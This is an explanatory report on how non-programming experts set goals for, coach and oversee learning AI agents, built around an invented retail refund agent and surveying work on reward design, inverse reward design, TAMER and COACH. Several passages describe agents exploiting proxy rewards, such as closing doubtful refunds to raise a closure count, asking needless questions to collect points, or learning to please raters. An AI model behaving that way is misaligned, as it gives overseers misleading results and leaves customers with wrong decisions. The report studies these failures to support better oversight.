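# How non-technical experts set goals for, coach and oversee learning AI agents

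## Learning agents and the people who manage them

An AI agent is software that carries out a task in several steps, choosing each step based on the result of the previous one. Most current agents run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write plausible continuations of its input. Developers connect the model to tools such as a customer database or a payment system so that it can take actions as well as answer questions. Unlike a chatbot that only explains a shop's returns policy, an agent can read a complaint, look up the order, compare it with the policy and refund the customer.

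A *learning agent* is an AI agent whose later behaviour changes because of earlier experience or feedback. It may keep notes on past corrections or rewrite its own instructions, or a developer may retrain its underlying model on people's reactions. The feedback increasingly comes from *domain experts*, people who know the work the agent does but do not build or program AI systems, such as claims handlers or recruiters. Much of what they do resembles supervising a junior colleague, but a colleague who takes in a correction will normally remember it the next day. An agent can apologise, redo the case correctly and then make the same mistake with the next customer if the correction did not change its notes, instructions or underlying model.

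In an invented example, a kitchen-appliance retailer uses an agent to handle refund requests. The agent can pay a refund, refuse one or pass the case to a person. Its manager is a support lead who has run the customer-service team for years and has never written code. The retailer's written policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery. In its first week, the agent refuses a refund to a customer whose kettle arrived cracked, because the customer wrote on day 34. The support lead knows that her team has never applied the limit to goods damaged in transit, so she tells the agent that damage on arrival is different and that it should refund this customer. The agent pays the refund. Whether it will treat the next cracked kettle the same way depends on whether and where her instruction is stored.

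### Where a correction can end up

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of the research on how agents store experience, describe an agent's choice of action with a short formula. Without its subscripts it reads:

a = π(o, m, Q)

Here *a* is the action and π is the *policy*, the rule the agent uses to choose an action in a given situation. In a language-model agent, the policy depends mainly on the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The letter *o* stands for what the agent observes at that moment, including the part of the current exchange it can see. The letter *m* stands for whatever it has retrieved from memory, and *Q* for the task specification (instructions, goals and constraints).

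Hu and colleagues use the formula to define memory, but it is also useful for sorting corrections by what they change. Retraining changes π, a stored note changes *m*, and an edit to the written instructions changes *Q*. A remark in the chat changes only *o*, which starts afresh when the next customer writes in, so an agent that merely follows the remark has not learned anything in the sense that matters to its manager.

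| Where the correction goes | When it takes effect | Who can read it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | At once, for that conversation only | Anyone who can open the conversation | Withdraw it, or start a new conversation |
| Written instructions or skills | The next time the agent loads them | Anyone with access to the document | Restore the earlier wording |
| Agent memory | The next time the agent retrieves the entry | The manager, if the entry is plain text and the product displays it | Edit or delete the entry and any summary that absorbed it |
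| Model weights | After a round of training and testing, often weeks or longer | Nobody directly; only behaviour reveals it | Return to an earlier version of the model, or train again |

Written instructions are the simplest of these for somebody who does not program. A variant, the *skill*, is a written procedure, sometimes with example files, that the agent opens only when a task calls for it. In a published interview about agents that the work-management company Asana builds on Anthropic's models, Anthropic says that users set up an agent by describing its role, giving it instructions and pointing it at the right projects, with no engineering expertise needed. Both companies sell the product, and an agent may not follow its instructions, however easy they are to write. Still, the support lead can add a line exempting damaged goods from the 30-day limit, and a colleague can read it and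 remove it.

Memory is more complicated. Hu and colleagues divide it into formation, evolution and retrieval, and a correction can be lost or distorted at each stage. In formation, the agent selects what to keep, usually without storing the whole exchange. From the kettle case it might store "refund this customer", which is too narrow, or "kettles have no time limit", which is wrong. In evolution, the system merges entries, settles conflicts between them and discards what looks useless, so a good note about damaged goods could be lost when the system merges it with an older one that allows no exceptions. In retrieval, the agent searches its store for entries relevant to the current case. If the next customer writes that a toaster "came in pieces", the search may miss a note about cracked kettles.

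How much of an agent's memory a manager can see depends on the design. Asana's *AI Agents Built for Teams* describes its agent's memory as essentially a list of text facts, each linked to the objects it concerns, which a person could in principle read through. Other designs store memory as numerical representations that a person can't interpret by reading them. Hu and colleagues also count what a model holds in its weights as memory, which they call "parametric". Managers mostly encounter the word "memory" in a narrower sense, meaning the facts, preferences and procedures that an agent stores and reuses in later sessions. Some products now show these in a panel.

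The weights are the slowest place to put a correction. Hu and colleagues give the difficulty of updating weights quickly as a reason for agents to have memory. A developer who wants to change the weights gathers many judgements, runs a training procedure, tests the result and releases a new version. The support lead's sentence about the kettle might be one example among thousands, and nobody can locate it in the weights afterwards. Going back to an earlier version removes it, along with everything else the model learned in the same round. She will seldom have access to this process, since the model's supplier usually controls it. The supplier can also replace the model her agent runs on, and the agent's decisions may then change even though she has corrected nothing.

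Removing a lesson doesn't reverse the actions an agent has already taken because of it. If the agent learned a bad rule on Tuesday and the support lead deletes it on Friday, someone still needs to review the refunds from those three days.

### The management loop

Managing a learning agent is a loop of five steps: setting a goal, watching the agent, giving feedback, checking what changed, and intervening.

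To set a goal, the support lead has to say what a good refund decision is, in more detail than "keep customers happy and costs down". She watches the agent by reading a share of its decisions and any record it leaves of how it reached them. Her feedback can be a remark, a score, an edited reply or a new line of instructions. Feedback meant to change future cases as well as the present one is *coaching*, and vendors have begun to sell tools for it. She then checks what changed. For example, she might give the agent two refund requests on day 40, one for a cracked toaster and one for an undamaged one, to see whether the new rule has spread to cases it should not affect. She intervenes when a problem cannot wait for the agent to learn, using measures such as reversing a refund, taking a class of cases away from the agent or switching it off.

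An agent's *overseer* is the person responsible for noticing and correcting its errors, whatever their job title. In a small firm, the support lead does all five steps. In a larger one, an operations director may set the goal, with team members rating replies and the IT department able to switch the agent off. Overseers may also tire, and read decisions less carefully in the tenth week than in the first.

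The check is the easiest step to skip. A manager who corrects an employee can usually take a nod as evidence that the employee will apply the correction next time. An agent's acknowledgment is almost worthless as evidence, because it comes from the current conversation, and the agent may have none of that conversation available when it handles the next case.

### Who does this work now

Predictions about managing agents are easier to find than counts of people doing it. Some of the most quoted predictions come from Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025), for which a research firm surveyed 31,000 knowledge workers in 31 markets in February and March 2025. In the survey, 41% of leaders expected their teams to be training agents within five years, and 36% expected them to be managing agents. Among employees, 21% expected to manage agents.

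These figures cover Microsoft's "leaders", people at mid to upper job levels with some influence over decisions, rather than managers in general. Microsoft has a separate category for anyone who manages a team, but reports no equivalent figure for that group. The survey also asked only which activities respondents "could" see becoming part of their own job or their team's within five years, so a vice-president who ticked the box may have had subordinates in mind. Expectations went further in a later survey by the consultancy BCG (2026), in which 65% of managers and leaders believed that agents would take over at least half of their job within three years.

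Estimates of how many people already manage AI at work depend heavily on the question asked. In the same BCG survey, which covered close to 12,000 people in more than a dozen markets, nearly half said their roles had shifted toward managing and directing AI instead of doing the work themselves. Salesforce, which sells agents, surveyed 2,132 knowledge workers in Australia and New Zealand with the polling firm YouGov, and 37% said they already delegated specific tasks to agents.

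Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) uses a stricter test. It covers 20,000 people in ten countries who already use AI at work, and places 16% of them in its most advanced group. People in that group had to report using agents for complex or multi-step work, routinely redesigning workflows around AI and taking part in shared, repeatable practices. Since 36% of the group work in IT roles, even the 16% figure is a poor guide to how many support leads or claims handlers direct agents. Microsoft also reports 15 times as many active agents on its office platform as a year earlier, but it counts an agent as active if it was used on a single day in four weeks.

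Asana's August 2025 survey of 2,025 knowledge workers in the United States and Britain is more useful on what goes wrong. According to The AI Economy's *Workers Hesitant to Trust AI Agents with Their Work*, 77% used agents, most often for meeting notes, organising documents and scheduling. HR Dive reports that 62% considered agents unreliable and that 54% thought they would create extra work, with teams having to correct or redo outputs. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability in IT* says that six in ten workers "who manage AI agents" had trouble with confidently wrong output. However, The AI Economy reports that 57% of workers had this complaint, and the other accounts describe the respondents simply as knowledge workers. The ITPro figure therefore probably describes workers in general, not specifically those who manage agents.

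The share of work that people delegate is also uncertain. HR Dive reports 27% as the share workers *would* delegate today, while The AI Economy reports it as the share they already delegate.

The AI Economy reports that in the survey, 56% of workers complained that agents were not learning. Elizabeth Greenberg, writing for the news site Digit, also lists ignored feedback among the common complaints. Many of the tools may have had no way to store corrections, or they may have stored them without users being able to tell. These problems have different remedies, but the survey does not show which one workers faced.

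Responsibility is often unclear as well. A third of Asana's respondents thought that no human was responsible for an agent's mistakes or did not know who was; 22% named the end user and 20% the IT team. The AI Economy reports that only 19% of organisations monitored error rates and 12% reviewed the agents that employees had built. Microsoft's 2026 survey suggests that these gaps persist among heavier users. Only 26% of its advanced group said that their team had documented, repeatable agent workflows, human handoffs and quality standards, compared with 19% of everyone else.

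Nearly all of this evidence is self-reported, and most of it comes from companies that sell agents or advice. It seems safe to say that many office workers now delegate to agents, but we don't know how many coach them by giving corrections meant to last. The closest thing to a count comes from a survey of 400 senior data and technology executives, which MIT Technology Review Insights ran in July and August 2026. Snowflake's *Putting Agentic Analytics to Work*, which includes the survey, describes analysts as spending more of their time validating agents' output and feeding corrections back. But this is the executives' account of their analysts, who are fairly technical. Only 24% of the executives said their organisations could evaluate all the insights their agents generated.

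### The experts' time

That shortage of checking is also the theme of MIT Sloan's *What effective AI leaders already know*, a November 2026 article about the work of the school's professors Katherine Kellogg and Rama Ramakrishnan. Its main point is that building an agent now takes little time, while validating its output takes much more. Validation needs domain experts, and organisations have to reward them for their time and expertise. Another point is that people tend to work through one task at a time, whereas managing agents means keeping track of many at once. Kellogg draws on case studies she developed with leaders at large firms in technology, banking and other industries. The article offers these points as advice, without measurements, so it doesn't show how much expert time an agent takes.

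MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR) quotes an executive whose organisation lets people use generative AI in a solution only if they have the expertise to challenge its output. CISR considers the rule wise but points out that it creates a bottleneck, because the people who can challenge the output are also the ones doing the most complex and valuable work, and checking takes time away from it. Wiesenfeld, Karunakaran and Kellogg add in *AI Experiments Need Domain Experts. Here’s How to Support Them* that organisation-wide AI projects need the experts' buy-in as well as their time, because the experts have to work out how the technology could rearrange their own workflows.

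For the retailer, this means that the support lead's paid hours are part of the cost of its refund agent. If she coaches the agent on top of a full job, she will probably check less of its work than she should, and the retailer may not notice until refunds go wrong.

### What European law requires

Oversight will be a legal duty in some uses. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output), disregard or reverse the system's decisions, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary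 competence, training and authority.

"High-risk" covers listed uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, as well as AI in certain regulated products. A retailer's agent that decides refunds on kettles is probably not high-risk, but one that screens its job applicants almost certainly would be.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

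## Setting goals an agent can act on

An experienced colleague who hears "settle refund requests fairly and quickly" can fill in the rest from memory of similar cases. An agent needs the goal in a form that it can use when choosing an action, or that a developer can use to test or train it. Four forms are common:

- A *written instruction* is text the agent reads, such as "refund goods damaged in transit whatever the date".
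- A *hard limit* is a rule that separate software enforces, such as a block on refunds above £200 until a person approves them.
- A *scored test* is a set of cases with a way of marking the agent's decisions, such as 100 past refund requests and the share it handled correctly.
- A *reward* is a number that tells a learning system how good an action or outcome was. Training changes the agent so that it collects more reward.

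The support lead can write an instruction herself, but for the other three she usually depends on a developer or software to translate what she means, and the translation can change the goal.

### Written instructions

Instructions mostly fail by leaving things out. Suppose a support lead tells an agent to "refund goods damaged in transit whatever the date". This covers a request on day 34 for a refund on a cracked kettle, but it also covers a customer who first reports a dent after eleven months, which she probably didn't consider. She may not notice this by rereading the instruction, so she has to see what the agent does with it.

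*PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) documented this problem among domain experts. From January to April 2024, the researchers observed 19 workshops in which nine mental-health clinicians drafted rules for how OpenAI's models should answer users' mental-health questions. The clinicians had no model that followed their draft, so they couldn't check whether a rule worked or had side effects. They also spent a lot of time on wording, but sample conversations led to more substantial suggestions. One clinician realized from these conversations that the model should ask how severe a user's dark thoughts were and how long they had lasted.

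Feng and colleagues then built an editor in which small groups write rules together and test them immediately on sample conversations. Twenty-two experts, ten in mental health and twelve in law, used both this editor and a simpler one. In the full version, 51.9% of the rules they wrote were new relative to published rules from OpenAI, Anthropic and an earlier project with lawyers, compared with 18.2% in the simpler version. New rules are not necessarily better, and when the experts rated the work of another group in their field, work from the two versions scored about the same. Both editors let people test their rules on a live model, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of testing. It is a little worrying that the experts accepted every rule the software suggested, even though one of them said the suggestions weren't always quite right.

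The participants were real domain experts, but the chatbot they steered did not learn. The practical lesson for the support lead is to test a new instruction on a dozen old requests before it goes live.

### Hard limits

A language model can overlook an instruction. Software that blocks an action does not depend on the model following instructions, but it still has to enforce the rule the manager meant.

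*U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies goal setting with a planning tool for people who don't program. The user writes each requirement in ordinary language and marks it as a hard rule or a soft preference. A language model translates the hard rules into temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "A must happen before B". The software then translates them back into English for the user to accept or delete. A program called a model checker checks the proposed plan against the accepted rules, and another language model rates the plan from one to five stars on the soft preferences.

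The translation was imperfect. On 36 rules that participants had written, its output had an average text similarity of 83% to the researchers' own versions. Most of the differences were trivial naming differences, but some changed the rule. For example, a requirement to give the cook a snack *during cooking* became a requirement to give the snack at some point. A user who reads the English version closely may catch such errors.

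Twelve general users, recruited through university mailing lists, rated the tool as more useful with both hard rules and soft preferences than with neither. Their ratings for that version did not differ significantly from those for a version with soft preferences only. Six of them were frustrated when the software mistranslated a hard rule or missed a violation, and participants regarded even one missed violation as unacceptable. Users seem to mind each failure more when a rule is presented as certain to be followed.

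In a second study, closer to the support lead's situation, six domain experts used the tool on planning tasks from their own work. They included two university programme managers, a grants accountant and a construction superintendent with 32 years' experience. They relied mainly on hard rules for things like budgets, deadlines and regulations, and often left the soft preferences blank because they found them harder to put into words. Five of the six found the tool useful, but the experts had only about an hour with it and no alternative to compare it with.

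An agent can also follow every rule and still leave much of the work undone. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), a language model turned plain-language policies into formal limits for a retail agent. The agent then followed the rules 100% of the time, but its utility score was only 42.11%. Limits that the researchers wrote by hand gave identical results, so the automatic translation did not cause the low score. The agent's small model may explain part of it. The experiment did not test whether managers can write such policies.

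### Scored tests and proxy measures

A *proxy measure* is a measurable stand-in for what the manager wants. For refunds, a tempting one is the closure rate, the share of requests the agent settles without passing them to a person. It is tempting because a computer can count closures, whereas someone has to read a case to tell whether the agent settled it correctly.

Suppose a developer offers the support lead two policies for the agent and tries both on the same 100 requests. The numbers are invented.

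| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Closed correctly | 60 | 62 |
| Closed wrongly | 10 | 23 |
| Passed to a person | 30 | 15 |
| Closure rate | 70% | 85% |
| Score at +1 per correct and −3 per wrong closure | 30 | −7 |

B's closure rate is 15 percentage points higher than A's, but B makes only 2 more correct closures and 13 more wrong ones. If a correct closure earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, A scores 60 − 30 = 30 and B scores 62 − 69 = −7.

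The penalty of 3 is arbitrary, but the ranking hardly depends on it. With a penalty of *c* points per wrong closure, A scores 60 − 10*c* and B scores 62 − 23*c*. A is ahead whenever 13*c* is greater than 2, so when *c* is above about 0.15. B is the better choice only if a wrong refund decision does less than about a sixth as much harm as a correct one does good.

The calculation also assumes no penalty for passing a case to a person. If each handover deducts *h* points, A leads when 13*c* is greater than 2 + 15*h*. If *h* is half a point, the break-even value of *c* rises to about 0.73, still well below 3. A retailer with very expensive staff and very cheap kettles could legitimately prefer B, but it would need to make that argument openly, because the closure rate alone doesn't show it.

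Someone still has to mark the cases, and some teams save the experts' time by giving a language model written criteria and having it do the marking. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study, followed a team doing this for a chatbot that had to meet teaching standards. The developers drafted the criteria and explained to domain experts that an automated judge would apply them. The experts then revised the draft, looked at how the judge had applied the first version and tried out the chatbot. Later, the team combined expert input with automated scores and the developers' own judgement, because the developers felt they had learned how the experts would apply the criteria. This saves time, but a developer's idea of what an expert would say is also a proxy, and it can go out of date because people often change their criteria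 after seeing results.

### Rewards

A misleading test score can cause a manager to choose the wrong agent. When developers also use that score as a reward, training pushes the agent towards whatever raises it. An agent that earns a point for every case it closes may learn to close doubtful cases that it should pass on.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises the problem. A true reward function, *r\**, assigns a value to every outcome according to the designer's preferences. In practice it is too complex to write down exactly, so the agent optimises a proxy, *r̂*. For the support lead, *r̂* might be the number of closures, while *r\** would also account for the 23 wrong closures and perhaps the customers who never came back.

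The best evidence on how well people write rewards comes from *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* by Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023). They surveyed 24 practitioners of reinforcement learning, the kind of training that uses rewards, and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

They then gave 30 people an hour each to train a simulated agent. All 30 had used reinforcement learning in research or taken a course that covered it in depth, and more than half were doctoral students. The agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its goal is to be fed for as many of 200 steps as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and thirst returns at random. Participants set four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. They also chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

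Participants could have used a simple reward that gave 1 point for every step on which the agent was not hungry and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it. But 97% of participants added other rewards or penalties to guide the agent, and 53% ended up with a reward that failed to encode the task, because in at least one layout of the grid the highest-scoring strategy was not the intended one.

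The usual cause was that people scored each situation by how good it looked in isolation, which 83% did at some point. One participant gave +1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, +0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for both. This is a defensible ranking of situations, but the agent collects reward at every step, so with these numbers its best strategy was to stay at the water and drink indefinitely.

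The support lead could make the same mistake with refunds. If she gives +1 for a correct closure and +0.3 for each helpful question the agent asks the customer, five questions earn 1.5 points even if the refund is never settled. An agent that maximises its total then has a reason to keep asking questions.

Booth and colleagues also found that people fitted their rewards to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one of three standard algorithms. If this carries over to commercial agents, a reward that works well today could work badly after the supplier changes the model, although results from a small grid are weak evidence for that.

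No managers took part. Booth and colleagues cite earlier work by Knox and Stone in which non-experts who gave an agent feedback were similarly short-sighted about how rewards add up. Managers would therefore probably make this error too, and there is little reason to expect them to do better than people with training.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

If trained people write faulty rewards in a toy world, an agent probably shouldn't take a reward literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent treat the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, interpreted in light of the situations she had in mind when she wrote it.

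In one example, an engineer called Alice rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. Her test maps contain dirt and grass but no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise lava. A robot that follows her reward literally will drive straight through the first lava it encounters.

The method rests on an assumption about designers: the better the behaviour that a reward produces in the training environment, judged by what the designer truly wants, the more likely she is to have written that reward. In symbols:

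P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) ∝ exp(β · E[w\*ᵀφ(ξ)])

Here w̃ is the stated reward, written as a list of weights, w\* is the intended reward and M̃ is the training environment. The symbol ξ stands for a course of action that an agent following w̃ might take in M̃, and φ(ξ) lists its relevant features, such as the number of grass squares it crosses. The true value of that behaviour, w\*ᵀφ(ξ), is the sum of those features multiplied by their intended weights. E averages this value over the courses of action the agent might take. The number β is how good the agent assumes the designer is at writing rewards, and at β = 0 her stated reward gives the agent no information about the intended one.

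The agent then uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards from the stated reward to the intended one:

P(w\* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w̃ | w\*, M̃) · P(w\*)

The last term, P(w\*), is how plausible an intended reward was before the agent saw the stated one. The calculation takes a lot of computation, because to get a proper probability the agent must work out the behaviour that would have resulted from every other reward Alice could have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use approximations.

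A penalty on lava would have changed nothing on Alice's maps, so the agent cannot rule out that she wanted one. For a manager, this means the agent stays uncertain about exactly what the manager's tests did not cover. The researchers combined this uncertainty with cautious planning, in which the agent picks the plan that does best under the worst of the plausible rewards.

Suppose the retailer's support lead approved a reward after seeing it work on 100 requests, none of which involved damaged goods. One reading of her reward gives +1 for refusing any claim after day 30. Another gives +1 for refusing ordinary late claims but −5 for refusing a late claim about damage. Both fit the 100 requests. When the cracked kettle arrives on day 34, refusing the claim could earn +1 or −5, while passing it to a person earns 0 on either reading, so a cautious agent passes it on.

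In simulations, agents that reasoned this way entered lava less often than agents that took the reward literally, even when nothing in their input identified it as lava. But the same caution also makes an agent avoid pleasant surprises, and a refund agent that handed off every unfamiliar request might not save much work. The researchers supplied the rewards in these experiments themselves and left studies with human designers for later.

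Booth and colleagues see their results as support for the approach. In the easier layouts, 83% of their participants' rewards worked, compared with 47% in the hardest. This is roughly what one would expect if people write rewards for the situations they are picturing, so that the stated reward is informative but incomplete. However, 5 of the 30 rewards failed even in the easier layouts. Participants' habit of scoring each situation in isolation is another problem, because it is a systematic error and the model in *Inverse Reward Design* does not account for such errors.

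Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be more useful than caution alone. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) develops a version of this idea with a robot that names the feature its reward leaves unclear, such as a laptop or a nearby person, and asks for demonstrations. The robot always named the right feature in the user study, so the study can show how people respond to a good question, but not how often a robot would identify the right feature.

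### Building a goal from small choices

Most people find it easier to choose between two results than to put a number on one. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, rely on this in a three-step process for non-experts. The first step breaks the task into fundamental objectives and finds measurable outcomes for each. The second picks a small set of those outcomes for the reward. In the third, the person says which of two results she prefers, and her answers set the weights of the outcomes.

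In the refund example, the third step could begin with the support lead choosing between policies A and B. If she prefers A, her penalty for a wrong closure must be above 0.15. She could then compare A with a more cautious policy C, which closes 48 requests correctly and 2 wrongly. C scores 48 − 2*c* against A's 60 − 10*c*, so C wins if the penalty *c* is above 1.5. From these two choices, the developer can narrow down a penalty that the support lead might have struggled to name. Shi and Knox contribute the workflow and the mathematics behind it, and they do not claim to have shown that managers give consistent answers.

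EARS, the method in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), instead has a language model answer such questions on the person's behalf, stating preferences based on a plain-language objective. Its rewards were closer to the true one than those a model wrote directly in every setting except a traffic simulation with a realistic description of the goal. However, the researchers wrote the descriptions themselves from a reward they already knew, a considerable advantage that a real manager would not have.

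In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026), people watched videos and rated whether an agent had followed a written specification, but they didn't write the specification themselves. The paper also found that machine-written rewards can be unreliable. For some tasks in a simulated kitchen, only 2 of 8 candidate rewards of the ordinary, single-level kind produced an agent that could finish the task.

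The most developed attempt to help non-experts specify a large task is Scalable Interactive Oversight, which Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. The task is to produce a requirements document for a website, a description of what the site should do that a coding agent could then build from. The method works as follows:

1. The user types a short request, such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform".
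2. A language model breaks the request into a tree of topics under five headings: product overview, core functions, non-functional requirements (such as speed and security), business rules and user experience.
3. At each end point of the tree, the model asks questions that the user can answer by selecting or ranking options. The user can also answer that she doesn't care or doesn't know.
4. The model summarises the answers and adds them to a running record of her preferences.
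5. It revises the rest of the tree in light of that record, then moves to the next topic.
6. When no topics remain, a model writes the document from the tree and the record.

To measure how well the method captured what users wanted, Zhou and colleagues had a language model write a requirements document for each of 37 real websites and treated it as the user's hidden intention. Each newly generated document was scored by the share of those requirements it satisfied, as judged by another language model. The researchers compared the method with free-form chat and with commercial coding tools that wrote the document without asking any questions.

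| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no questions | Free-form chat | Scalable Interactive Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the method scored 0.554 against 0.359 for free-form chat, which is the headline gain of 54%. Its gain over the coding tool that used the same model was about 19%. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the method barely beat the coding tool, at 0.618 against 0.597. Even the best result missed a third of what the user supposedly wanted.

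All the scores in the table come from simulated users, played by a language model that was given the hidden document and told to behave like a non-expert. In a check on 272 samples, the model's choices matched those of human annotators 67.7% of the time, while the annotators matched one another 72.2% of the time. That is decent for a simulation, but it is weak evidence that a busy manager would get through the whole tree or still answer carefully by the end.

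The study tested the method with only one real user, a hired non-expert who worked through ten cases with GPT-5. Scores rose as that person answered more questions. But the person was following requirements supplied by the researchers, so the test does not show that managers can use the method to express their own goals. The study also reports no comparison with free-form chat for these ten cases.

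Zhou and colleagues also trained the model that asks the questions, penalizing it whenever a simulated user answered "don't care". This raised the average score slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536, and adding a reward based on expert-style evaluation of the documents raised it to 0.559. A low rate of "don't care" answers is another proxy. A model could achieve it by asking about things people enjoy having opinions on, much as agents can learn to please the people who rate them.

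For refunds, a similar process might show the support lead a cracked kettle on day 34, then an undamaged one, then a dent reported after eleven months, and ask each time whether to refund, refuse or pass the case on. Nobody appears to have tested this on a working refund agent. Zhou and colleagues warn that the running record can amplify an early misunderstanding, because each answer shapes the questions that follow. If the support lead chose "fast decisions" over "careful decisions" at the start, the model might drop the topic of damaged goods before she could mention it.

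## Teaching with scores, comparisons and demonstrations

A support lead who can't put her whole goal into words can usually still tell a good refund decision from a bad one. She can score the agent's decisions, say which of two results she prefers, or decide some cases herself for the agent to copy. She can also write down what the agent got wrong, which the next section covers.

Scores, comparisons and demonstrations change an agent only when a training procedure uses them to produce a new policy. The same thumbs-up can have quite different effects under different procedures. Researchers developed most of these procedures on games and simulated robots, so the refund examples in this section are adaptations with invented numbers.

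### Predicting the score: TAMER

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement". It is meant for people who can judge a task but may not be able to program. The trainer watches the agent and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. From these scores the agent learns to predict what the trainer would give each possible action, and it takes the action with the highest prediction:

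a = argmax Ĥ(s, a)

Here *s* is the situation, *a* is an action and Ĥ is the predicted score. When a real score *h* arrives, the agent moves its prediction by a fraction of the error, h − Ĥ(s, a).

In this basic version, the agent explores only because the trainer criticises it. Suppose the fraction is one half and every prediction starts at 0. The agent refuses the refund on the cracked kettle and the support lead gives it −1, so its prediction for refusing such requests falls to −0.5. Refusing now ranks below the two untried actions, so on the next damaged item the agent tries one of them and passes the case to a person. If she scores that −1 as well, only refunding is still at 0, and the agent will try it next. But if she politely gives +0.3 for passing the case on, the prediction for that action rises to 0.15, and the agent will pass every later damaged-item case to a person without ever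 trying a refund.

A TAMER agent is designed to choose the next action with the highest score, without adding up future scores. Knox and Stone assume that the trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects when she scores it. Ignoring future scores avoids the problem from the previous section, where an agent could keep asking helpful questions to collect points. A TAMER agent closes the case instead, because closing it correctly scores +1 and another question scores only +0.3.

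Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and 19 trained a simulated car to rock its way out of a valley. In each group, at least a quarter could not program. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared an average of about 66 lines. The strongest automatic methods learned nothing in their first 100 games but eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, so human scoring led to faster early learning but much lower final performance. In the car task, the four trainers without a computer science background did at least as well as the 15 who had one, though four people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

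*Deep TAMER* (2017) extended the method to a video bowling game. After 15 minutes of training, all nine agents matched or beat their own trainers' average scores. Each trainer's average came from only two games, which made it an easy standard to meet, but the result suggests that people can coach an agent past their own level at a task they can judge.

### Judging against current behaviour: COACH

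Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves, but had not tested this. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* with crowdworkers who trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square without stepping on green ones. The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and the dog behaved accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same "alright" route, a detour that avoided the green squares.

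Participants scored each step from −50 to 50, and whether they praised or blamed the dog for the same step depended on what it had done before. People who had been watching a bad dog gave the first step of that final round an average of +9.8, while those who had been watching an alright dog gave it −18.3 and those who had been watching a good dog gave it −10.8.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a method around this finding and called it COACH, for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". It treats a score as an estimate of the *advantage* of an action, meaning how much better the action is than what the agent would normally do:

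A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* and behaving as usual afterwards, and V(s) is the value of behaving as usual from *s* onwards. Suppose that, for a damaged item, the support lead values a refund at 1, a handover to a person at 0.4 and a refusal at 0, and that nothing later in the case matters. Early on, the agent refuses 80% of such requests, hands over 10% and refunds 10%, so V is 0.14. After training, it refunds 90% and splits the rest evenly between handovers and refusals, so V is 0.92.

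| Action on a damaged item | Value | Advantage early on | Advantage after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 1 | +0.86 | +0.08 |
| Pass to a person | 0.4 | +0.26 | −0.52 |
| Refuse | 0 | −0.14 | −0.92 |

Passing the case on deserves mild praise at first, when the agent would usually have wrongly refused a refund, and criticism later, when it could have just paid. Praise for refunding shrinks almost to nothing as refunding becomes normal. A supervisor treats a trainee in much the same way.

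After each score *f*, COACH changes the numbers θ that determine the policy:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

The symbol π(s, a) is the probability that the agent takes the action, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction to move θ to make that action more likely. The learning rate α sets the size of the step. Dividing by the probability gives a rarely chosen action a larger update, which makes up for how seldom the trainer sees it. A positive score makes the action more likely, a negative score makes it less likely, and a score of zero changes nothing.

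The crowdworkers fit this theory only in part. People evidently judge relative to past behaviour, but they don't calculate advantages. When an alright dog takes its usual route, the advantage of each step is about zero, yet people gave it the harshest average score of the three groups. They may have been losing patience with a dog that wasn't improving.

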